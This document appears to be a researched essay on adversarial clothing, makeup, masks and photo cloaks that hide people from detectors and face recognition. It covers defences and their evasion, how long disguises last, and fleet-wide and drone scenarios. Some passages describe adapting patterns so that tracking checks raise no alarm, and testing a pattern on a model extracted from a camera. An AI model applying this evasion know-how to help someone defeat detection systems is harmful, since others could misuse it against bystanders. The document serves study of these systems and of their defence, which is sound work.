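ObjectSeeker could process 25 frames a second with eight graphics cards and other optimisations. That might be reasonable for one important entrance, but not for thousands of street cameras. Xiang and colleagues suggest running it on only some frames, or on recordings.

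In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues against a single known attack, the certified defence ObjectSeeker kept an average precision of 69 to 71% on two detectors, while the uncertified NutNet kept 86 to 87%. ObjectSeeker's guarantee, however, covers attacks that nobody has designed yet. Researchers are still trying to extend such guarantees from the laboratory to working systems. PatchCleanser's guarantee can be checked only on labelled test pictures, and *MRCert* (2026) presents a certification method for classifiers already in use.

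### More frames, angles and sensors

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes a check for use in vehicles that compares the detector's output with its output from an earlier frame. If the output changes sharply, the program looks for the pixels that caused the change. This suits a patch that hides a pedestrian who was visible a moment earlier. Someone who walks into view already wearing an adversarial shirt may cause no such change, because the detector had not detected them in the earlier frame either.

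*FlyTrap* (2025) reports tests of similar checks on drones that use a camera to follow a person holding a patterned umbrella. One check, PercepGuard, uses the last ten bounding boxes to judge whether the target moves like a pedestrian. It raised an alarm 60.7% of the time against the original pattern. When the researchers computed a pattern that also kept the boxes' movement plausible, the alarm rate fell to 2.8%. Such adjustments lowered the attack's success score by at most about ten percentage points.

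Another check, VOGUES, compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's and also follows the person's pose. It raised alarms 88.8% of the time against the original pattern and 52.4% of the time against the adapted one. It also raised false alarms 66.3% of the time for a plain umbrella, more often than it caught the adapted pattern.

Attackers have also begun to design clothes for whole video sequences. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern over consecutive frames of a moving figure filmed by a high camera. They report that it resisted both NAPGuard and Sparse4D-v3, a system that uses several frames to build a three-dimensional model of the scene. Checks that rely on tracking are also vulnerable because, as Long and colleagues found, a printed board can make the tracker assign a person's identity to a false box.

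A second camera at a right angle to the first is probably a better investment than a second algorithm on the same view. In the nine-defence study, the clothes were least effective from the side. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that defended detectors did worst within about 30 degrees of straight on, with scores 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. But the system has to combine the two views so that a clear sighting by one camera counts even when the other misses the person.

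Thermal cameras should defeat most printed patterns, because ink changes a shirt's colour but hardly its temperature. Some attacks now work against both visible-light and thermal cameras, including the heated T-shirt by Long and colleagues. Adding a thermal camera still makes the attacker's task harder, because that shirt needs heating pads, a temperature controller and a power bank, whereas an ordinary adversarial shirt only has to be printed.

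A depth sensor measures how far away each surface is, so a flat print shouldn't change the shape it records, though a bulky coat or an umbrella might. Sparse4D-v3 infers depth from camera pictures, so testing it doesn't show how a depth sensor would respond. Gait and body matching often depend on a person detector, so a shirt that defeats the detector could defeat them too, unless the system finds moving figures some other way.

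### A person at the screen

A human reviewer can still notice someone the detector misses, but it is hard to decide which pictures the reviewer should check. DetectorGuard, an older certified defence, raises an alert when it detects a possible patch. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, it raised false alerts on 2.4% of ordinary pictures in one collection and 5.2% in another. At one picture a second, even the lower rate would give a guard 86 false alerts an hour from a single camera, though many would probably come in clusters from the same scene.

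Checking a few frames at random would avoid this problem. The guard would only need to look for people without boxes, and the operator could choose how many frames to check based on the staff available. These checks would miss most wearers, but they could reveal that a pattern had started to work against the cameras.

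## How long evasion methods have lasted

A disguise can stop working when an operator replaces the software behind the camera, and the wearer may never find out. Most studies tested each disguise once, so they can't show how long it keeps working. Longer records exist for makeup designed in 2010, the masks people wore during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a program that alters photographs before people post them online.

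### Makeup against one face detector

The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 for his master's thesis at New York University. It used makeup and hairstyles to hide a face from the Viola-Jones detector, which was then the standard way to find faces in pictures. Viola-Jones slid a small window across the picture and compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. In most faces, for example, the eyes are darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. The program discarded a window as soon as it failed any of 20 to 25 stages of these comparisons. Harvey therefore reversed the usual light and dark areas with makeup, and let hair fall over an eye or the bridge of the nose.

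Harvey's project page, *CV Dazzle*, gives results for five looks against four versions of the detector. Four looks defeated every version, and the oldest defeated three. Harvey used posed photographs with passport-style lighting, so the results don't show how often the looks would have worked in the street.

Harvey says the whole security industry relied on Viola-Jones, which made it a "single point of failure". He estimates that security systems replaced it with neural networks between 2013 and 2016, so the first look lasted three to six years. The fifth, which the New York Times commissioned in December 2013, lasted three years at most, and some systems may already have stopped using Viola-Jones when readers first saw it.

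These dates show how long the Viola-Jones detector was in use. Neural networks were better at finding ordinary faces, and the makeup stopped working as a side effect of the change. Nothing in Harvey's account suggests that operators replaced Viola-Jones because of the makeup.

Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using the first five looks. In 2020 he designed two more to evade neural networks, but he gives test results only for the older ones. He was more pessimistic in HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021), which quotes him as saying, "Neural networks are anti-fragile. Attacking makes them stronger." He meant that developers mostly use adversarial attacks to strengthen their models.

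In January 2026, 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* described face paint as no longer useful against any system. That is slightly overstated, since the chevron that Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted on volunteers still made FaceNet fail about half the time. It is true of the 2010 looks, which still have a reputation for working about ten years after they stopped. According to an excerpt on the research blog beSpacific, Harvey told the reporter that he tries to point this out in all his texts, but that people find painting their faces more interesting.

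### Masks before and after March 2020

Pandemic masks are a better test of how fast developers adapt, because everyone knew about the problem, the covering hardly changed, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the results. NIST regularly tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2020 it used software to draw masks on photographs of travellers entering the United States, and each algorithm compared a masked photograph with an unmasked one from the same person's immigration application. NIST set the threshold so that at most one impostor in 100,000 would pass, and counted how often the algorithm failed to match a person to their own photograph.

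*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) reported results for 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (November 2020) added 65 newer ones.

| Result with masks | July report, older algorithms | November report, newer algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the best algorithms, highest mask | about 5% | about 5% |
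| Failure rate of many others that did well on bare faces | 20–50% | 10–40% |
| Increase in the median failure rate, mask below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Increase in the median failure rate, mask over the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Increase in the median failure rate, mask up to the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

The median failure rate on masked faces was only about 25% lower than before the pandemic. NIST didn't know which developers had tried to adapt their algorithms to masks, so this median probably combines algorithms redesigned for masks with others that weren't.

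Some developers improved much faster. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, a set of slides by Ngan and colleagues from October 2020, shows one developer's failure rate falling from 43% before March to 5% in July. The drop came within about four months of NIST's mid-March cut-off, although the developer may have started work earlier.

The best algorithms had less room to improve. According to the same slides, one algorithm from before mid-March already failed on only 2.4% of masked faces, matching the low end of the range for the best algorithms in November. Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors* reports that in an update that autumn, the same companies stayed at the top of the masked ranking and a new algorithm came third. Some companies had also started working on masks earlier. NEC, whose software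 British Transport Police use, said it had dealt with masks in Japan and other parts of Asia since 2009 or earlier, according to Biometric Update's *NEC America explains top biometric accuracy finish for masked faces*. So an operator whose supplier already handled masks well may not have needed to adapt, while a customer of a weaker supplier had to wait for a new model.

By December 2023, the best algorithm failed to match 0.60% of masked faces and 0.13% of unmasked ones, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results. The page lists a false match rate of one in a million, ten times stricter than in 2020. If that is correct, comparing the failure rates with those from 2020 understates the progress. But a mask still made the best algorithm fail between four and five times as often, compared with six times for the strong algorithm from before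 mid-March 2020. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from better face recognition in general.

### Real masks and real cameras

NIST used existing photographs with masks drawn on in plain colours. The US Department of Homeland Security tested volunteers who wore real masks and walked up to cameras. In autumn 2020, it tested 60 combinations of camera system and algorithm on 582 people. The median combination identified 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers* (2021). The best identified 96% of masked people.

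Companies had only about two months to adapt their products for the 2020 trial, the official in charge, Arun Vemury, told Defense Daily. They had another year before the 2021 trial, in which systems identified an average of 86% of masked people and 95% of unmasked people, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to nine, although the 2020 figures are medians and the 2021 figures are averages.

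Three quarters of the errors in 2021 happened while the system was taking the photograph. In 2020, the median camera system failed to photograph 14% of masked people and 6% of unmasked people. An operator who replaces only the recognition algorithm could therefore leave most of the errors uncorrected.

All these people were cooperating. The volunteers wanted the system to identify them, and most of the travellers in NIST's photographs were looking at the camera. NIST also didn't test anything that covered the eyes. A protester in a mask and goggles with their head down hides much more of their face, so the improvement since 2020 probably overstates how well software can now recognise them.

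### Photographs that can't be changed

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, tried to protect people from companies that collect photographs from the internet to build face recognition systems. Their program slightly alters a person's photographs before they post them. The alteration, called a cloak, is too faint to notice but moves the photograph's embedding towards that of a stranger. For a photograph *x* and a photograph *y* of the stranger, the program looks for the cloak δ that minimises

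distance( Φ(*y*), Φ(*x* ⊕ δ) ), with |δ| < ρ

Here Φ is the network that computes embeddings, ⊕ means applying the cloak to the photograph, |δ| measures how visible the cloak is, and ρ is the highest visibility the user will accept. If a company collects only cloaked photographs of a woman, it links her name to the wrong embeddings. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, its embedding is far from the stored ones, so the system identifies her as someone else.

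Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, and every time in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. People downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

A year later, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued in reply that a company collecting photographs has an advantage over users. Once the company has copied a cloaked photograph, the user can't change that copy, but the company can apply every new model to it for as long as the user's face stays much the same. To keep protecting the user, the cloak would have to fool all of those models.

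Their experiments used photographs of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the protected user. Against an ordinary model, Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, raised the error rate from 8% to between 55 and 77%. The researchers then ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained the model to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. After that, the model recognised protected users as reliably as it did other people. This is easier than the adversarial training of person detectors, because cloaks already applied can't be adapted to the new model.

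A company could also wait for newer models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, was clearly effective only against the model its developers had used to compute the cloaks. An update in April 2021 fooled several common models but not MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. OpenAI had released CLIP in the same month as LowKey. Little waiting was necessary, since models that defeated all three releases either already existed when they came out or needed only some extra training.

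Users couldn't restore their protection by switching to the improved cloak. The new cloak normally fooled one model every time, but that model made errors only 6% of the time when half of a person's photographs had the old cloak and half had the new one. Even one unprotected photograph online could greatly weaken the protection.

Face recognition has continued to improve since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells it, announced in August that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 submission in a NIST test of border photographs. The company is describing its own result, which doesn't concern cloaked photographs, but it suggests that waiting for better algorithms can still help.

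### From photographs to clothes

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues excluded disguises from their conclusion. They wrote that attacks worn in front of the camera favour the attacker, because the operator has to choose a defence first and the attacker can then design something to defeat it. Shan and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, that any operator can easily defeat worn patterns by updating the model.

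The disagreement arises from differences in who can respond last. A researcher with access to the updated model can compute a new pattern overnight and print it, as Zhang and colleagues did against defended detectors. But the pattern on a shirt bought two years ago is fixed, like the cloak on a published photograph, and the shirt's owner usually doesn't know when the operator changes the model.

Patterns on clothes may last longer than cloaks, which are faint changes to photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed cloaks on four networks from around 2015 and found that they worked against other networks of that time but had little effect on later ones. Clothes change much more of the picture. The outfit that Zhou and colleagues computed on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, still hid its wearer in 84% of frames from YOLOv8, which was released five years later. Updating to a newer detector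 in the same family may therefore not be enough to defeat a full outfit.

### Searching stored footage again

How long a disguise has to work depends on whether the camera's operator needs an answer immediately. Someone who only wants to avoid setting off an alarm needs the disguise to work once. If a live system misses a wanted man at a station, the police lose the chance to stop him there, even though a better model next year might show that he passed through.

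The wearer can't alter stored footage any more than a published photograph, and the operator can search it again with every new model, as Petrelli and colleagues in effect did in their 2024 rerun. If each new model had a 30% chance of recognising someone in a recording, and the models failed independently, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real models share weaknesses, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it can only rise as the operator tries more models on the same recording.

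How long the operator keeps the footage therefore matters as much as the pattern. If the operator deletes recordings after a month, a better model can defeat the pattern in them only if it becomes available within that month.

A better model may defeat a computed pattern in an old recording, but it can't recover a face that the wearer covered completely.

### Four delays before a pattern stops working

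To defeat a new pattern, an operator has to notice that the system is failing, collect examples, retrain the model and install the update. Researchers have measured only parts of the time this takes.

Nobody has measured how long operators take to *notice* a pattern. With masks, they knew at once. A shirt that prevents detection raises no alert, so operators learn of the failure only if someone watches the video. Suppose that one passer-by in 10,000 wears such a shirt, it always works, and a guard checks 100 randomly chosen people a day. The guard will find the first wearer after about 100 days on average. If 50,000 people pass each day, around 500 wearers will have gone undetected in that time. An operator who updates the model for other reasons may also defeat the pattern without noticing it, as happened with CV Dazzle.

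*Collecting examples* can be quick. NIST used free software to draw masks on more than five million photographs, and a developer could do the same to make training data. A company can make as many examples as it likes with a public tool such as Fawkes. One clear photograph of a printed shirt might be enough to paste its pattern onto pictures of other people, but no study reports how long an operator took to do this.

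Li, Zhu and colleagues needed under two days of computing time to retrain a model with adversarial training. A company would also have to test the new model on ordinary pictures, which could take much longer. The mask tests give a more realistic figure of roughly two to four months for some companies to notice the problem, collect data and retrain. This is probably close to the fastest that companies can respond, because masks were everywhere and customers badly wanted a solution.

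*Installing* the update is the least documented step. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* notes that a submission to its test doesn't show whether an algorithm is in any commercial product. Developers submit new algorithms often. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that NIST updated its one-to-one results in January 2026 and again in March, when half a dozen returning developers submitted new software. But a police force may keep an older version for years, especially because changing the algorithm means computing new embeddings for every stored face. The only rough indication of this delay is Harvey's estimate that the security industry took from 2013 to 2016 to drop Viola-Jones.

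Given these figures, it is not safe to assume that an operator will defeat a pattern within weeks or that the pattern will keep working for years. A company that runs its model on a central server could update it for all its customers in a day, while an old camera with a built-in model might never receive an update.

### Secret patterns and popular ones

Designers can try to lengthen the delays by keeping their designs secret. Fast Company Middle East reports that the noRecognition project hides its strongest patterns and makes a different one for each buyer. Harvey gave similar advice for CV Dazzle, saying it worked best when a look was unique to its wearer and never copied.

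Keeping a pattern secret mainly delays the collection of examples, since cameras can record it as soon as someone wears it in front of them. A camera company could also buy a shirt. If every garment had a different pattern, one shirt wouldn't directly reveal the others, but patterns from the same program may share features. Fawkes computes a different cloak for each photograph, yet Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a network on pictures of 25 people, and it then picked out the cloaked pictures of 20 others with 99.8% precision and recall. They had unlimited use of the tool, whereas the program behind noRecognition isn't public, so an operator would have fewer examples to learn from.

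Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might prevent this kind of training, but they call designing such an attack an open problem. Even if someone solved it, the protection could fail against a better model whose developers had never heard of the attack. Clothes face the same problem, since the adversarially trained detector in the study by Zhang and colleagues resisted an outfit that was not used in its training.

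A rare pattern may last because operators have little reason to respond. Defences can reduce accuracy, and few customers would accept more errors on ordinary people in order to detect a few people in unusual shirts. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found a way to limit this loss in face recognition. Their system used its most accurate model first and ran a more robust one only when the match was uncertain, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures.

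If thousands of people wore the same pattern, it would no longer single out its wearer, and independent testers could check whether it worked. But operators would also have a reason to respond and many examples of the pattern to work with. This happened with masks in 2020, when health rules made them common and developers began to improve their software within months. A mask still hides the mouth and much of the nose after the software improves, whereas a shirt gives its wearer no protection once its pattern stops fooling the detector.

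## Whether one pattern could blind a whole fleet: a calculation

Nobody has published a test of one pattern on a whole fleet of cameras. Any estimate must combine rates measured on single cameras or in digital tests with assumptions about how the cameras' errors are related.

"Blinding a fleet" can mean hiding one wearer from every camera or hiding everybody from every camera. A shirt can at best do the first, because it lowers the score only of the box around its wearer. To hide everybody, nearly everybody would have to wear the pattern. If it worked 96% of the time and one person in five wore it, the fleet would still detect 81% of people. For the fleet to miss nine people in ten, 94% would have to wear it.

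The other way to hide everyone is to attack the cameras. Lasers, paint and umbrellas work on one camera at a time, but a fault in shared software can expose many at once, without any adversarial pattern. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that at least 60 of Flock Safety's Condor cameras were open to anyone online, along with control panels for changing their settings.

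### A hundred frames on one camera

The clothes that Zhang and colleagues made for an undefended detector hid their wearers in 96% of frames. Suppose a wearer spends ten seconds in front of a camera that records ten frames a second. The detector would find the wearer in four of those 100 frames on average. If the result in each frame were independent of the others, the chance of no detection in all 100 would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%, so the clothes would nearly always fail to get their wearer past the camera.

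Real frames are not independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same pose, folds and light, so a miss usually follows a miss. Tests of the outfit made by Zhou and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this effect. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames, and in every frame of 39.6% of the clips, which lasted about three seconds. If frames were independent, the detector would miss the wearer throughout about that share of clips only if each clip had six frames, since 0.862⁶ is about 0.41. The clips therefore gave the detector the equivalent of about two independent chances a second, however many frames the camera recorded.

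At that rate, there are about 20 chances of detection in ten seconds instead of 100, and the probability of no detection is 0.96²⁰, or 44%. This figure is rough because it applies the timing from one outfit to another, but it is probably much more accurate than 1.7%.

Some systems also wait for several detections before they raise an alert. The table shows the chance of getting past the camera without triggering an alert. The last column assumes 20 moments of five frames each, where all five frames in a moment give the same result.

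| Detections in a row needed for an alert | 100 independent frames | 20 moments of five identical frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 44% |
| 2 | 86% | 44% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 44% |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 97% |

If frames were independent, the four detections would rarely be consecutive, so a rule requiring two in a row would give the wearer an excellent chance of evading the system. When frames come in groups of five, the same rule doesn't help, because one bad moment produces five detections in a row. The rule helps the wearer only if it requires more consecutive detections than a typical bad moment produces.

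Misses also come in runs. Huang and colleagues simulated a camera 4.5 metres above a junction and counted the longest run of frames in which YOLOv2 missed a figure in their adversarial clothes. The median was about 11 frames and the maximum about 29. They also tested four trackers. The clothes lengthened the longest gap in tracking from 10 frames to 74 with DeepSort, and from 8 to 47 with ByteTrack. With QDTrack, which compares people's appearance over time, the gap was 13 frames with or without the pattern. SiamRPN++ follows a target by matching its image and doesn't use the detector, so its gap grew only from 6 frames to 8. However, a person or another system has to identify the target first. Two cameras with the same detector but different trackers could therefore lose the same person for very different lengths of time.

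### Five models or one

Suppose the wearer passes five cameras, and the pattern gives each one a 60% chance of missing them. If the cameras run five different models that err independently, the chance that all five miss the wearer is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they all run the same model and always err together, the chance is 60%.

A rate of 60% is slightly high for a pattern that has to work on many models. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports digital tests of eight patches, each computed on a different detector, against all eight detectors. Each patch's average success rate across the detectors was between 46 and 58%, but the rates for individual detectors varied widely. The patch computed on YOLOv2 succeeded 67% of the time against YOLOv3, 34% against YOLOv4, 36% against YOLOv5, 53% against Faster R-CNN and 58% against SSD. If these five detectors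 failed independently, the patch would defeat all of them only 2.5% of the time.

The detectors' misses wouldn't be fully independent, though, because different models share weaknesses. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that the choice of models matters more than their number. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 worked 87% of the time on YOLOv2, while patterns computed on YOLO models worked only 4 to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Suppose four cameras run closely related YOLO models that always err together, with a 60% miss rate, and the fifth runs an unrelated detector that misses the wearer 30% of the time. All five then miss in 18% of cases, compared with 60% for the four related cameras alone. Models in the same family don't always share a weakness, however. The much newer YOLOv12 still found 92% of people in clothes that Huang and colleagues computed on YOLOv2.

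Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make a group's decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is the most accurate one for each member. They had hiring and lending in mind, but the five cameras can also illustrate the result. Suppose the operator replaces five different models with a single model that the pattern fools only 30% of the time. Each camera becomes harder to fool, but the chance that all five miss the wearer rises from 8% to 30%.

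Using different models also has drawbacks for the operator. If each camera guards a separate door, an intruder needs only one of them to fail. An intruder who could find out in advance which cameras the pattern fools would have a 99% chance of finding at least one among five independent models, compared with 60% if the cameras shared a model. False alarms also add up. If each of the five models wrongly flags 1% of passers-by, and they flag different people, nearly 5% of passers-by set off at least one alarm.

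### One robust camera in ten

An operator might not want to change every camera. Suppose one camera in ten, placed at random, runs an adversarially trained model. Zhang and colleagues designed one outfit to fool the undefended detector and another to fool several versions of the detector. Each fooled the undefended detector in 96.1% of frames. Against an adversarially trained model, the first outfit worked in 5.5% of frames and the second in 64.8%.

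A person who walks past ten cameras has a 65% chance of passing at least one of the robust ones, even though the first outfit's success rate, averaged over the fleet, falls only from 96% to 87%. The table gives the chance that all ten cameras miss the wearer. It treats the success rates measured on single frames as the chance of getting past a whole camera, which is optimistic for the wearer because a camera records many frames.

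| Fleet and clothes | All cameras err independently | Cameras with the same model err together |
|---|---|---|
| No robust cameras, either outfit | 67% | 96% |
| One in ten robust, clothes for the undefended model | 25% | 37% |
| One in ten robust, clothes for several models | 48% | 74% |

So a small minority of cameras running a different model makes a pattern much less effective if it wasn't designed for that model, but the loss is much smaller for a pattern designed for both.

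Where the robust cameras are placed can matter more than how many there are. If one covers the only entrance to a station, everyone who comes in passes it, and the first outfit's chance of getting past all the cameras falls to about 5%, even if the other nine miss the wearer every time. Having a robust camera and an ordinary one cover the same spot also helps the operator notice the pattern, because if only one of them detects a person, that is a sign that something is wrong.

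### How alike the cameras in a real fleet are

Flock is the obvious candidate for a homogeneous fleet. Truthout's *A Vast Camera System Now Feeds Information to Police on Drivers* gives an estimate of around 80,000 cameras in more than 4,000 American cities. The company leases its cameras instead of selling them, which presumably makes it easier to keep their software the same. Security researchers found them running the same discontinued version of Android. If the cameras also share a detector, someone could test a pattern on the model file that Swearingen reportedly took from one of them, and the pattern wouldn't have to transfer to a different model to work on thousands of others.

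However, that figure is not a count of person detectors, because many of Flock's cameras read number plates. The Condor models follow people and can zoom in on their faces automatically. Cameras that share an operating system may still run different detectors, or different versions of the same one. A person who crosses several towns may also pass cameras from Flock's competitors, which include Motorola's Vigilant and Axon's Fusus.

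Police face recognition can be more uniform, as with the single NEC algorithm that British Transport Police use. Fleets from different suppliers may still share training data. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people, and found that sharing training data reliably increased this overlap. The tests used fairness benchmarks, not cameras, so they support the general idea but don't show how large the effect would be for adversarial patterns. For suppliers who start from the same open detector, trained on the same public photographs, the 8% in the second calculation is probably too low.

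The 60% is probably too high, because cameras running the same model still differ in height, lens, light and threshold. In simulations, the clothes designed by Huang and colleagues worked almost every time from camera angles up to 60 degrees, but only 57% of the time between 80 and 90 degrees, when the camera was almost overhead. One of their patterns succeeded 42% of the time on a sunny day and 79% on a clear night. Part of that gap would exist without the pattern, since the detector missed 6% of figures in ordinary clothes by day and 31% at night. The pattern itself added 36 percentage points by day and 49 at night.

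Tests by Liang and colleagues showed that the detection threshold matters too. But when Huang and colleagues filmed their real clothes with cameras mounted at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors, the success rate averaged about 75%, with no significant difference between the two. A pattern can evidently work despite some of the variety in a fleet if its designer has planned for it.

Dela Cruz and colleagues cite studies that argue nobody should trust a robustness claim tested on only one kind of camera. They were writing about defences, but the warning applies equally to a wearer. If the five cameras with one model erred together half the time and independently the other half, all five would miss the wearer in 34% of cases. No one has measured where a real fleet falls between 8% and 60%.

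### Drones that choose their own targets

Military drones are a more complicated case because they move, and some have no operator who could correct a mistake. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone towards the station and its software chose the target near the end of the flight.

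Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator, so no person could have rechecked the images for a missed target. If they all ran the same model, which seems likely for drones launched together, a disguise that hid the target from one would probably have hidden it from the rest.

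The computer in the wreckage was also unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the code and work out which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. This could give them something close to white-box access to the whole group, depending on what else they recovered. The knowledge may soon go out of date, since the commander of the city's air defences says in DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them.

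Investigators have found the same Nvidia module in four families of Russian weapons, according to DroneXL, but the modules could be running different models. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, gave better evidence of shared software when he wrote that Russia was using an earlier drone, the V2U, to train its neural network. If the Molniya carries a version of that network, a weakness in one drone may exist in the other.

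Shared data could have a similar effect on the other side of the war. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that an American company, Enabled Intelligence, plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine. Many products trained on the same footage could learn the same blind spots, though so much varied footage should also leave each model with fewer of them.

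Full autonomy is still unusual. Meduza notes that until now, both armies had used machine vision widely only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on drone autonomy, describes the Bumblebee, another drone Ukrainian soldiers use, which can pick a target from a database and pursue it with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

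Antipov (2026), in *Невидим для человека и для ИИ*, reported in October that Chinese researchers had made a camouflage, modelled on the octopus, that deceives both the human eye and neural networks. Earlier, *FlyTrap* described tests of patterned umbrellas against drones that follow a person. Neither result shows what the model in a Molniya would do, and it might respond quite differently.

A printed pattern can do little at the start of an attack because the drone is too far away to see it clearly. If the drone's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 40 degrees, a person a kilometre away is four or five pixels tall, and a print on the chest fills about one pixel. The pattern could matter only once the drone is close enough to resolve it, when the person has little time left to do anything else.

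The LB.ua interview also discusses dummy targets. A good dummy looks like a tank or a gun, so it exploits what a detector has learned correctly. It should therefore work on many models, and perhaps on human pilots too. An army that didn't know which model the other side was using might do better with plywood dummies than with a computed pattern.

### When a machine detects nobody

A fixed camera that misses someone does nothing, as the wearer intends, but a moving machine may keep moving. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so each second of missed detection uses up a large part of its stopping distance.

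Patterns can affect the kind of detector that self-driving vehicles use. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* concentrates on the largest person in each picture, who is usually nearest the car and the most dangerous to miss. Its patches succeeded about half the time on photographs from seven collections made for self-driving research. The tests were digital and didn't include a whole vehicle. Many vehicles also carry radar or laser sensors, which detect obstacles whether or not the camera software labels them as people.

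Those vehicles may then treat the wearer as an unknown object. That is safe if they stop for anything solid, but less safe if they give a box less room than a person. A warehouse robot might keep moving slowly, as it would to push through a plastic sheet. A security system could instead rate an unidentified moving shape as more suspicious than an ordinary pedestrian. The wearer usually cannot find out which rule applies.

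With weapons, the result depends on what the machine is searching for. A drone trained to attack people might pass over someone it fails to detect, but one trained to attack vehicles and hold off when people are nearby would no longer hold off. The Zaporizhzhia drone was reportedly looking for propane tanks. It failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, so a shirt that hid them from person detection would not have protected them from the blast.

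Mislabeling a person could be worse than failing to detect them. The patch that made a detector report a teddy bear was harmless on a surveillance camera, but the same kind of error in a weapon could cause it to classify a person as one of the objects it is built to target.

### A limit on repression, or a danger to bystanders

Some flaws like these may be worth leaving unrepaired for political reasons. Governments have always needed many people to watch or suppress a whole population, and some of those people refuse orders, leak documents or deliberately ignore what they see. Automated cameras and weapons reduce the number of people needed. A flaw that any citizen can exploit with a cheap garment would force the government to put people back at the screens and on the streets. This argument is stronger for a homogeneous fleet, because one freely published pattern could help everybody at once.

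The calculations give only modest support for the idea that one pattern could blind a whole fleet. A pattern might get its wearer past one camera, or past several running the same model, but a few robust cameras in the right places would remove most of that protection unless the designer knew about them. The government can also retrain its models without announcing it, or ban the garment, as Hong Kong banned all face coverings. It doesn't need to catch every protester, because many will stay at home if they can't tell whether the garment still works.

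The argument against such flaws is that anyone can exploit them, whatever their cause. Soldiers, kidnappers and burglars can wear the same shirt as protesters, and an intelligence service is better placed than a protester to extract a model and compute a pattern for it. People who haven't chosen to hide can also be at risk, since even random camouflage sometimes hid its wearer in Wang and colleagues' simulations. If an operator responds by lowering the detection threshold, the system makes more false detections. On a street camera these waste a guard's time, but on an armed drone they could kill somebody.

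There is a reasonable case for tolerating the flaw in fixed cameras, because a miss does the wearer no physical harm and the worst result for most operators is a lost alert. For machines that move or shoot, the danger to bystanders seems to outweigh that case. But both kinds of machine share the same streets, so a person wearing a shirt to hide from a surveillance camera will also be wearing it in front of cars. A designer could try to compute a pattern that lowers the score on surveillance detectors while keeping it high on those used in vehicles. That might work if the models were very different, but if both came from the same open detector, any pattern that hid the wearer from the camera would tend to hide them from the car.
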